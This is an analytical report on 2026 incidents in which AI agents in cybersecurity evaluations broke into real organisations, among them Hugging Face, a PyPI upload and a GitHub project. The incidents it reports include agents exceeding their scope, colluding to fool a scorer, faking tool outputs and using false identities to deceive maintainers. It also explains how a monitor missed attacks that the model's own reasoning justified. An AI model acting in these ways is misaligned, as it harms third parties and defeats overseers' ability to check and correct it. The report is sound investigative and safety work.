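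Giving each run its own copy of the server would have prevented the message board, which let the agents build on one another's work. One agent found the credentials, another reproduced the first exploit and posted it for everyone, and a third was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. But separate copies would have been expensive with tens of thousands of agents running in parallel.

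Faster detection would have helped too. OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A monitor is easier to design for an attack that has already happened, so this is weaker evidence than a successful test on a new attack. But the June alert had reached people who understood much of what was happening and still let the run continue. An alert is only useful if someone has the authority and the instructions to stop the evaluation.

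SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the lasting lessons predate the incident, such as isolating whatever executes code, granting as few privileges as possible and using short-lived credentials. That seems right about containment, but ordinary security practice can't explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

### What the agents were after

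In its first explanation, in July, OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database", and that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution".

Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion after six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

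Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see whether they had used the specified vulnerability. Agents with impossible tasks could not pass such a check honestly, so hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way to fool it, and they searched Hugging Face for records of earlier runs that might show how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not implemented the check, so an agent could have received full marks just by submitting the generated flag.

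Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour:

| Motive found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

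Most agents had more than one motive. When the classifier had to choose a main one, it picked the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely, and they note that agents may have wanted the records for reasons other than copying a solution. So the evidence suggests the agents were mainly after the scorer, but it doesn't rule out an interest in answers. OpenAI's August report still describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

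The difference matters for attribution. If the agents wanted answers, the case resembles the programming benchmarks, where an agent that finds a published fix may not know that anyone objects. An agent that already has the flag and tries to disguise how it got it must have some idea that the evaluators would reject the method. The agents' stated reasoning supports this second explanation, and so does their conduct, because many of them kept working when they could have submitted the flag and finished.

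It also means that removing the impossible tasks would probably have done more to fix the problem than keeping the solutions off the internet. That would make sense for agents that look up answers, but these agents would still have had a reason to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 22% that no model had ever solved.

The agents' interest in the scorer also led them to falsify some of the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contain tool outputs that agents successfully faked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could see, these fakes were all small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues examined, the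 agents were almost always trying to deceive automated checks and very rarely considered how to avoid detection by people.

### A careless test, or models that knew

Both readings were circulating by the end of August. In one, OpenAI gave persistent agents enormous budgets, a shared server with a history of break-ins and tasks they could not complete, and the agents did roughly what one would expect. Fortune (2026) took a similar view of the models in July, writing that they hadn't known they were hacking and were just completing a task. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's technical post-mortem and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

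Later experiments by OpenAI suggest that the set-up matters. OpenAI measured how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym, and preliminary results showed that its production harness and system prompt could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The production system prompt, a standing set of instructions, encourages the model to stay within bounds. OpenAI had used a lighter, more generic one for the evaluation. Unlike a classifier that blocks attacks, an instruction to stay in scope needn't hide what a model can do within that scope, so leaving it out may have had little benefit for the evaluators.

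The message board also put unusual pressure on the agents. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents, and they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. The 700 attackers don't show how most agents behave, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and most never appeared on the board. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began joined in.

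The transcripts support the other reading, that the models knew they were exceeding their instructions. Wijk and colleagues had 10 to 30 transcripts searched for signs of this and found that agents often acknowledged that their actions were unintended. They found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server. Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

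One agent recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and refused to take part. Another had found the stolen credentials and developed the first exploit, but vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because that would be social engineering. These cases show that the models could recognise a limit and act on it, which makes it harder to blame the test alone for the breakout. Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

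These findings have limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions in advance and could redact non-public information, although the investigators say they noted any redaction important to their conclusions. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts, and found that it tended to adopt the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. That would make the agents look better, so it is unlikely to explain the evidence that they knew. The investigators also had no access to the research model, so they couldn't rerun it with solvable tasks or without the message board. Anthropic later built a simplified replication, but that comparison is still missing for the original model.

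The second reading is stronger on what the agents knew. The set-up gave them a motive and a way out, but it didn't mislead them about whether Hugging Face was a permitted target. An agent in the clinic example would have had an excuse if it believed the messages were fake, but the agents here don't appear to have held any similar belief. OpenAI came to a similar view. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

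The two readings are also connected through the models' training. OpenAI found that some of its training tasks had been broken or had lacked the expected tools, and that it had rewarded models for getting around the obstacle. One agent had to set the time on a social media post but was given no way to do so. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. In a training run that contributed to the research model, such out-of-scope probing became more common as training went on. Faults in the training environments therefore probably helped produce a tendency that the model still had when it reached ExploitGym, and closing the leak in Artifactory would not have removed that tendency.

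## Test environments with open internet access, July and August 2026

OpenAI's agents had to break into a package server to reach the internet, but agents in several other evaluations that summer already had access. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for the leading developers, left a connection open by mistake, while AISI provided one deliberately. Frontier Security, a US cybersecurity startup, restricted its agent's traffic but still allowed connections to the site that held the answers.

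These faults gave the agents different reasons to think an outside computer was a fair target. The models that Anthropic and OpenAI tested with Irregular had a prompt saying they had no internet access. AISI's evaluators meant their agents to have internet access but gave them no rules on how to use it.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation,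 so Anthropic counts three incidents.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises involving Irregular's environments. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Because the prompt and the environment came from different companies, someone had to compare the two, or try to load an outside web page from inside the sandbox, to notice the contradiction.

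The most damaging incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given its fictional target company the same name as a real website. The model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into it. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and continued the attack.

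Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its fictional environment with instructions for new employees to install a software package that didn't exist. The model published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. To open an account there, it had to find an email provider that would accept it, and at one point it tried to get money for a phone number. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

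An internal research model also could not reach its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets online and broke into one company's application with basic techniques. Later it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected with the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July. By the time of the post, Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

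### How well Anthropic's first explanation fits

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it acknowledged that the distinction isn't perfectly sharp. The models had instructions to capture a flag and had been told they were offline, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to assume that real computers were part of the exercise. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing website alone would have been weak evidence that a model was on the real internet. The models had their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring, which Anthropic says would have blocked this behaviour in a released product.

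This explanation fits the internal research model best, because that model stopped once it had evidence that the target was real. Even so, Anthropic thinks the model should have stopped earlier.

It fits Mythos 5 less well. Early in the run, the model reasoned that if the internet was real, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites) and because the computers gave the year as 2026. The date is poor evidence, because a model's training data ends well before people use the model, so it should expect the current date to be later than any it has read about. When automated scanners began to install the package, the model took them for scripted actors and didn't reconsider. Anthropic said that, whatever the model believed,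 the lengths it went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

The explanation is weakest for Opus 4.7. Anthropic writes that models that recognised a system as real and kept going did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge. But it reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs in this incident. For the other two, it says only that the model recognised a real company and kept attacking it, and a false prompt can't explain what a model does after it stops believing the prompt.

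Anthropic also saw no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, but a model that takes reckless steps to finish an assigned task can still be misaligned.

Only the newest of the three models stopped, and Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might be responding better. It warned that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. The models faced different scenarios and clues, so the pattern could easily be due to chance. Anthropic revised its explanation in September after an alignment assessment of the transcripts.

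### The same evaluator at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Anthropic's review also brought other developers' incidents to light. Irregular notified OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. An Irregular spokesperson said the company had informed all the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

| Developer | When the tests ran | How the developer found out | Public account | First attribution |
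|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | Its own review of transcripts | 30 July | More a harness and operational failure than an alignment failure |
| OpenAI | Not stated | Notice from Irregular | 4 August | Misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | Early July | Notice from Irregular | 5 August | Misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | May | Notice from Irregular | 18 September | Not misalignment |

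OpenAI (2026) describes a test in which the fictional target's name matched a real domain, as in the Opus 4.7 runs. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for operating the site. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation but quotes none of the model's reasoning, so readers can't check whether the model ever worked out what it was attacking, as Opus 4.7 did.

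Mann made Meta's case public in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reporting that the Muse Spark 1.1 model had changed a company's internal systems. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports Meta's statement that the model accessed information and altered a website's database. The misconfiguration explains how the model got online, but not why it altered the database.

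Google's Gemini broke into three companies. Sabin reports that in one case it guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository. Google first decided not to disclose the incidents because it judged that they had done no damage. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* says Google confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, and compared them to a bug bounty. That comparison is too favorable to Google, because Gemini had no invitation, whereas a company running a bug bounty invites outsiders to look for flaws and tells them which systems they may test.

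Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google did not consider the behaviour misalignment. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it identified the companies as real. If so, that defends the model better than the test environment's open internet connection does, because it concerns how the model acted after identifying them. But the claim depends on Google's word, and Google didn't disclose which version of Gemini it had tested.

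Nobody noticed the open connections for months. Google's incidents date from May, and the earliest incident in Anthropic's July post dates from April. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions another Anthropic case from January. Irregular tested models for several competing developers, so one fault in its environments affected all of them. Each developer could see only its own results, and might have mistaken an attack on a real website for a quirk of its own model.

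### Irregular's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the scenario whose fictional company name matched a real domain. The exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data in a production database. Irregular normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to an existing company or website, but the check missed this domain because it was obscure. Irregular now plans to repeat the check before each run, since someone can register a matching domain after the exercise is built.

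The instructions gave the model the target's name and the internal addresses where it should find it. Irregular stresses that the instructions did not tell the model to attack the real domain. Anthropic's post doesn't mention the addresses. They slightly weaken the models' excuse, because a model that knew where its target was supposed to be had some reason to doubt that a website elsewhere was the target. However, Opus 4.7 looked elsewhere only after it had trouble reaching the simulated target. The internal research model went online for the same reason, and o1-preview had begun scanning its network in 2024 when its target failed to start. An unresponsive target therefore seems to be a common trigger, and evaluators can test for it before a run. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular explains why these targets were unreachable.

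Accounts differ on how the internet connection came to be open. Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding with its partner in one passage and to a misconfiguration in another. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. Sabin also describes the evaluations as typically having internet access. EconoTimes reports that at a Bloomberg event in November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said nobody had configured the isolation controls for these tests and cited time pressure. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations.

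These accounts would be consistent if internet access was on by default and someone had to turn it off for a closed test. Irregular could then correct the setting in a day, as Lahav says it did. But the same misunderstanding could happen with the next customer unless both sides write down what they expect and someone checks it.

According to Irregular, such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's rate is similarly low, at six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, although its total isn't limited to Irregular's tests. These rates don't show how often a model attacks a real system when it has the opportunity. Suppose that 4 of 50,000 simulations end in a real attack, which is 1 in 12,500. If the agent failed to reach its intended target in only 200 simulations, and all four attacks came from those 200, the rate in that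 situation is 1 in 50. Irregular gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of simulations, so outsiders can't calculate the rate among simulations where the model had the opportunity to attack.

Irregular also argues that the incidents were hard to detect because they were rare and the logs of a hacking exercise are full of attacks that the agent is supposed to make. This does make the incidents hard to find by reading transcripts or running a classifier on them. A test that should have no internet connection is easier to monitor, because any traffic that leaves it is a fault, whatever the agent is doing. Monitoring is harder when a test permits some internet access, which Irregular considers necessary at times because real attackers use the internet.

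Irregular doesn't believe the case reveals anything particularly notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour. It reasons that the real domain lacked several common security practices, so most of the leading models could easily have exploited it. That argument is sound for capabilities but doesn't apply to behaviour, because how easily a model can break into a website doesn't determine whether it should have tried, or what it did after recognising that the website was real. Opus 4.7 carried on, while Google says Gemini stopped. Irregular also had a commercial reason to avoid comparing the models, since their developers are its customers.

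Irregular adds that all the disclosures that followed Anthropic's are about the same underlying issue. Critics quoted in Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) consider this claim misleading.

### Access on purpose at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI's evaluation began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It compared a new cyber range, a simulated computer network used as a target in exercises, with an existing one. AISI tested seven models on the two ranges in 122 runs. AISI gave the models live internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

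In 10 runs, AISI found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one long sequence, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Willison (2026) reproduces parts of AISI's technical report that describe the most serious sequence, which lasted about 34 hours. The agent searched GitHub for keywords from the exercise and found an open-source project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the task. It proposed a change containing malicious code and used invented identities to press the maintainers to accept it. One suspicious outsider ran the code in an isolated environment, which the agent was briefly able to access. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and, a few minutes later, had a second false account back the denial so that the support would look independent.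 A maintainer refused the change, and AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI discovered this on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, which came from general monitoring rather than a system built to watch the evaluation. The agent might have continued for longer if it had used only ordinary web traffic, which AISI permitted. The person who gave the public warning had noticed the attack from the target's side while the agent was still running.

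This was not a sandbox leak in the strict sense, because the agents used a connection that AISI had given them. AISI says the virtual machines that separated the agents from its own systems held, and that no agent tried to break out of them. Irregular similarly told Bloomberg that its incidents "did not involve a sandbox escape", according to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. Both statements are accurate, but the agents had no barrier between them and the internet in either case, so the fact that they didn't break through one doesn't show restraint.

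AISI had chosen to allow open access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. All its other evaluations already had finer network controls. Willison was surprised that AISI had run these agents without any network sandboxing. Given that and the missing classifiers, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. The set-up made the attacks possible, but open access doesn't fully explain them, because AISI found no action of this kind in 112 of the 122 runs.

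#### What the prompt allowed

The prompt had two weaknesses. First, AISI did not tell the agents how they could and could not use the internet, or forbid social engineering (manipulating people to get access). AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Second, in a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope.

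However, OpenAI reports that the prompt identified the networks the agents were to attack and named several systems as out of scope. An agent could reasonably have been unsure whether it was allowed to register an account on an outside website to download a tool. It had much less reason to think that the networks in its prompt included a stranger's software project. The misconfigured prompts are a better excuse, but AISI says some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. Its post doesn't say how many of the ten runs had a misconfigured prompt, so readers can't estimate how much the misconfiguration contributed.

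News coverage of the case often used the word "unprompted", as in Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The word is accurate only in a narrow sense, because AISI had told the agents to attack other computers, but nobody had told them to attack these ones or to deceive people.

#### Whether the agent knew the people were real

In the technical report, as quoted by Willison, AISI says it is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people. There is evidence that the model mistook two unrelated developers for characters in the simulation. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* describes how it connected them with the exercise through coincidences, such as a term in one developer's email address that also appeared in the range's network records. The final version of its malicious code also relied on an address inside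 the range and would not have worked anywhere else, although earlier versions of the code could have harmed real users.

The deception is weaker evidence than it seems that the agent knew the maintainer was real, because an agent that believes it is fooling a simulated maintainer may time its false endorsements just as carefully. The deception does show that the model, without being told to, was willing and able to deceive someone to finish a task. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called the sequence the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour of this kind against a real person.

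Mythos 5 had less reason here than the models in Irregular's tests to believe that it was in a simulation. AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download real tools, and neither AISI nor OpenAI mentions a prompt telling the agents that they had no access. An agent that downloads working software from a public website has good evidence that the website is real.

#### Runs that affected one another

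Open internet access also undermined the measurement, because evaluators can give each run a clean sandbox but can't clear what earlier agents left on public sites such as GitHub. AISI found that one agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed.

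The agents in OpenAI's breakout had shared information through a server inside the test. AISI's agents used a public website, where no change to the sandbox would have removed the messages. Some of the later agents may have overstepped only because an earlier one had left them the means, so the rate of 10 runs out of 122, about 8%, isn't a reliable estimate of how often an agent would act this way on its own.

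AISI attributed the incident partly to its own design choices, which it wrote had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", and partly to the agents, which it wrote had shown signs of novel and potentially deceptive behaviour. This explanation seems to fit the evidence better than blaming the set-up alone, because the behaviour also appeared in runs with a solvable task. A rerun with the correct prompt, clear rules on internet use and no leftover accounts would give a firmer answer.

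### A filter that let an agent reach the answers

Frontier Security's case is much less serious. The company was testing the defensive security skills of Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 in an environment built with AISI's Inspect software. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, the network settings allowed some outgoing web traffic, including to GitHub. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that the model checked its network settings, confirmed that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's files and read the solutions. It did not try to attack any outside system.

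Frontier Security, which found the leak in its own test, blamed both the sandbox and the model. Its chief executive, Yaron Singer, told WIRED that Kimi K3's use of the loophole suggested the model lacked internal guardrails. Callahan reports that AISI blamed the tester's configuration. AISI's reply is about who should have closed the route to GitHub and doesn't address Singer's claim about the model.

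To show that Kimi K3 is less restrained than other models, Frontier Security would have to test them with the same instructions and the same access to GitHub. Cursor's auditor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up answers in much the same way in most of its successful runs, so this behavior is hardly unique to Kimi K3.

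## How Anthropic revised its explanation, September 2026

In July, Anthropic had mostly blamed the test set-up for its three incidents. According to that explanation, the models attacked real companies because they thought the companies were part of the exercise. Anthropic had inferred this from the models' chains of thought, where the models regularly called the real internet a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this inference on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and that it had been trying to disclose quickly.

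In its July explanation, Anthropic assumed that the belief came first and led to the attack. But a model strongly inclined to finish its task may instead adopt whichever belief lets it continue, then write that belief down as its reason. Transcripts of the two cases could look the same, so Anthropic needed experiments to distinguish them.

Anthropic now gives two diagnoses, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means that a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that favour justifying its actions. Recklessness is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. For example, an agent that finds a website with a valid security certificate shows biased reasoning if it calls the certificate a clever forgery without checking. It is reckless if it accepts that the website may be real and attacks it anyway. Clearer evidence should correct an honest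 mistake, but a biased model may explain it away, and a reckless one may accept it and carry on.

Anthropic had partly revised its explanation by 31 August, when it described the incidents as a failure of operational security together with two alignment issues, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, but it no longer thinks this fault explains what the models did once they were online.

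Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems before. In a business evaluation, Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, rationalised price-fixing after describing it as unethical. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had noted that the model sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. Anthropic still judged the alignment risk from Mythos 5 to be low when it released the model. Its pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and could not be solved within scope.

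### The runs that the July review missed

Anthropic's July review of about 141,000 runs relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate the incidents independently. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 (a version saved partway through training).

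Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including those of many evaluations unrelated to hacking and of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

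That result depends on Claude's judgement as a reviewer. In the same assessment, Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors, also a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated and the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the prompts, actions and tool outputs, the monitor flagged about 50%. A reviewer with the same weakness could miss other attacks that a model justified in its reasoning.

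The fourth incident began when Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. The model recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort it with a command, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

In between, it looked for other ways to reach the flag and found the open internet connection. It got into a third party's machine, found a password in a file there, and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed the system's settings to make access easier, and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it had used up its token budget.

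Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings a simulation. It treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning blocks, and considered that they might belong to someone else in about 1%. It never questioned whether it was authorised to attack them. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model tried to quit, but has not yet investigated it as thoroughly.

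The attempts to quit count in the model's favour, but they don't excuse everything that followed, since a model that can't end a run can still avoid doing harm for the rest of it. A working exit might well have prevented the attack. Anthropic tested this on the internal research model, whose target had also disappeared partway through its run, by changing the instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model found that its target was gone, the model ended the task within four turns every time. When the replay started later, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns in 40% of cases.

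### Testing what Mythos 5 believed

The incident that worried Anthropic most was Mythos 5 publishing a malicious package on PyPI. In a transcript of 1,881 actions, the model reached the real internet at about action 30, had committed to the package by about action 70, and did not manage to open an account and publish it until about action 1,400. Anthropic now believes that all 15 machines that installed the package belonged to security vendors, which scan new packages.

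Anthropic mainly read the chain of thought alongside the actions, although models don't always write out everything that influences them. In this transcript, Mythos 5 tended to interpret evidence that its environment was real as evidence of a simulation. For example, after finding many real web domains, it concluded that the simulated internet was very elaborate. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even though its plan had led it to look for cryptocurrency and a phone number, which are unlikely parts of a capture-the-flag task. Five times, it responded to signs that the environment was real by noting that its next step would work whether or not it was, though none of those steps was itself harmful.

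Anthropic tested whether the model could read the evidence correctly by showing fresh instances of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. These instances classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in about 1% of cases. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address whether it was real in the other 27%.

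Part of this gap could have an innocent explanation, because the fresh instances were asked directly and hadn't read the prompt's false assurance that there was no internet access. Even a careful reader would give that assurance some weight. Being asked directly can't explain much of the gap, because the model took a position on 73% of the outputs during the run and, if the fresh instances are right, got nearly all the real ones wrong. The false assurance is harder to rule out. Showing fresh instances the original prompt with each output, but none of the model's earlier reasoning, would separate the prompt's effect from the effect of that reasoning.

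Anthropic also cut the transcript at different points, inserted a follow-up question from a human and recorded the model's answer. The wording affects the answers, and "What's going on?" often gets a different reply from a direct question about the real internet. The pattern over time is more informative than any single answer. Just after committing to the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88% of answers. That fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package.

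The evidence had not weakened, so something else must have changed the answers. They also jumped from near zero to about 40% after the harness replaced an older part of the transcript with a summary, a step called compaction. A belief based on evidence shouldn't depend so much on how the harness stores the conversation.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not see, doing so in 27% of answers compared with 13% for an ordinary question. When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of those cases, it then claimed to be certain that nothing was real. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one example, it had put the chance at 5%, then called that "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1 and 2%.

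#### Changing the evidence

In resampling, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing what the model had just seen, and used another model to check whether Mythos 5 still took the action. This method doesn't depend on what Mythos 5 says about itself. But the edits can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and a restarted model may continue misbehaving simply because the transcript already contains its earlier misconduct.

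At action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to the package, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. At action 58, before the model had done anything harmful, the edits again did not significantly change its behaviour. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it would proceed regardless.

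This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If the model had attacked because it believed the target was fictional, changing that belief should have changed the attack. Whether the target was real may have made no difference to the model, or the model may never have relied on the belief it stated.

One intervention did work, in which Anthropic added a line to the previous tool output stating outright that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica. With that line in place, Mythos 5 never pursued its original route to uploading the package, though in 22% of replays it searched for a simulated place to upload it instead. So the model did change its behavior once the tool output made clear that the host was real. But real websites rarely carry such a notice, and a model that holds back only when it sees one could do a lot of damage.

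Anthropic then inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started it. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

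A statement of scope at the top of the prompt may therefore have little influence a thousand actions later. The missing scope rules in these exercises were a fault in the test, but adding them would probably not have been enough.

#### Looking inside the model

The fourth method was interpretability, which examines a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Anthropic used one tool that turns activations into a written description and another that measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a given word. The descriptions can be made up, and the second tool gives scores only for single words.

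At 234 actions in the run, Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's description included a signal that the environment was real, although the surrounding text contained no such doubt. Words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" also registered slightly more often than in a control sample. Anthropic calls this weak evidence and gives a benign reading of a related result. The tool sometimes described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing out an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have been summarising the text.

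Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most because researchers have the most experience with them. That preference is reasonable in general, but both methods depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately, and whether it did so was in dispute here. The resampling results are better suited to that question. They also compare similar cases, so they depend less on the calibration of the AI graders, which Anthropic used throughout and whose verdicts it could not check individually.

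None of this shows that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and no attempt to conceal what it had done. But the model's answers contradicted each other, so at least some of them can't have been honest reports of its beliefs.

### Opus 4.7 asked the wrong question

In July, the explanation had seemed weakest for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised a real company and kept attacking it. The September evidence makes the model's behaviour easier to defend. When Anthropic questioned it during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the target was a real operating company and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. Its favoured guess was that the organisers had arranged the exercise with a real company, because the website was reachable from the exercise network and had nearly the same name as the fictional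 target.

Its behaviour followed the belief about authorisation. Anthropic replayed the attack with different clues added:

| Clue added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 engaged the real system | Of which writing data, bypassing logins or scanning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the website stating that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
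| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 often continued after receiving evidence that contradicted its justification, while Opus 4.7 mostly stopped its attack once it had evidence that it lacked permission. A false prompt and a confusing name therefore explain more of Opus 4.7's behavior than of Mythos 5's.

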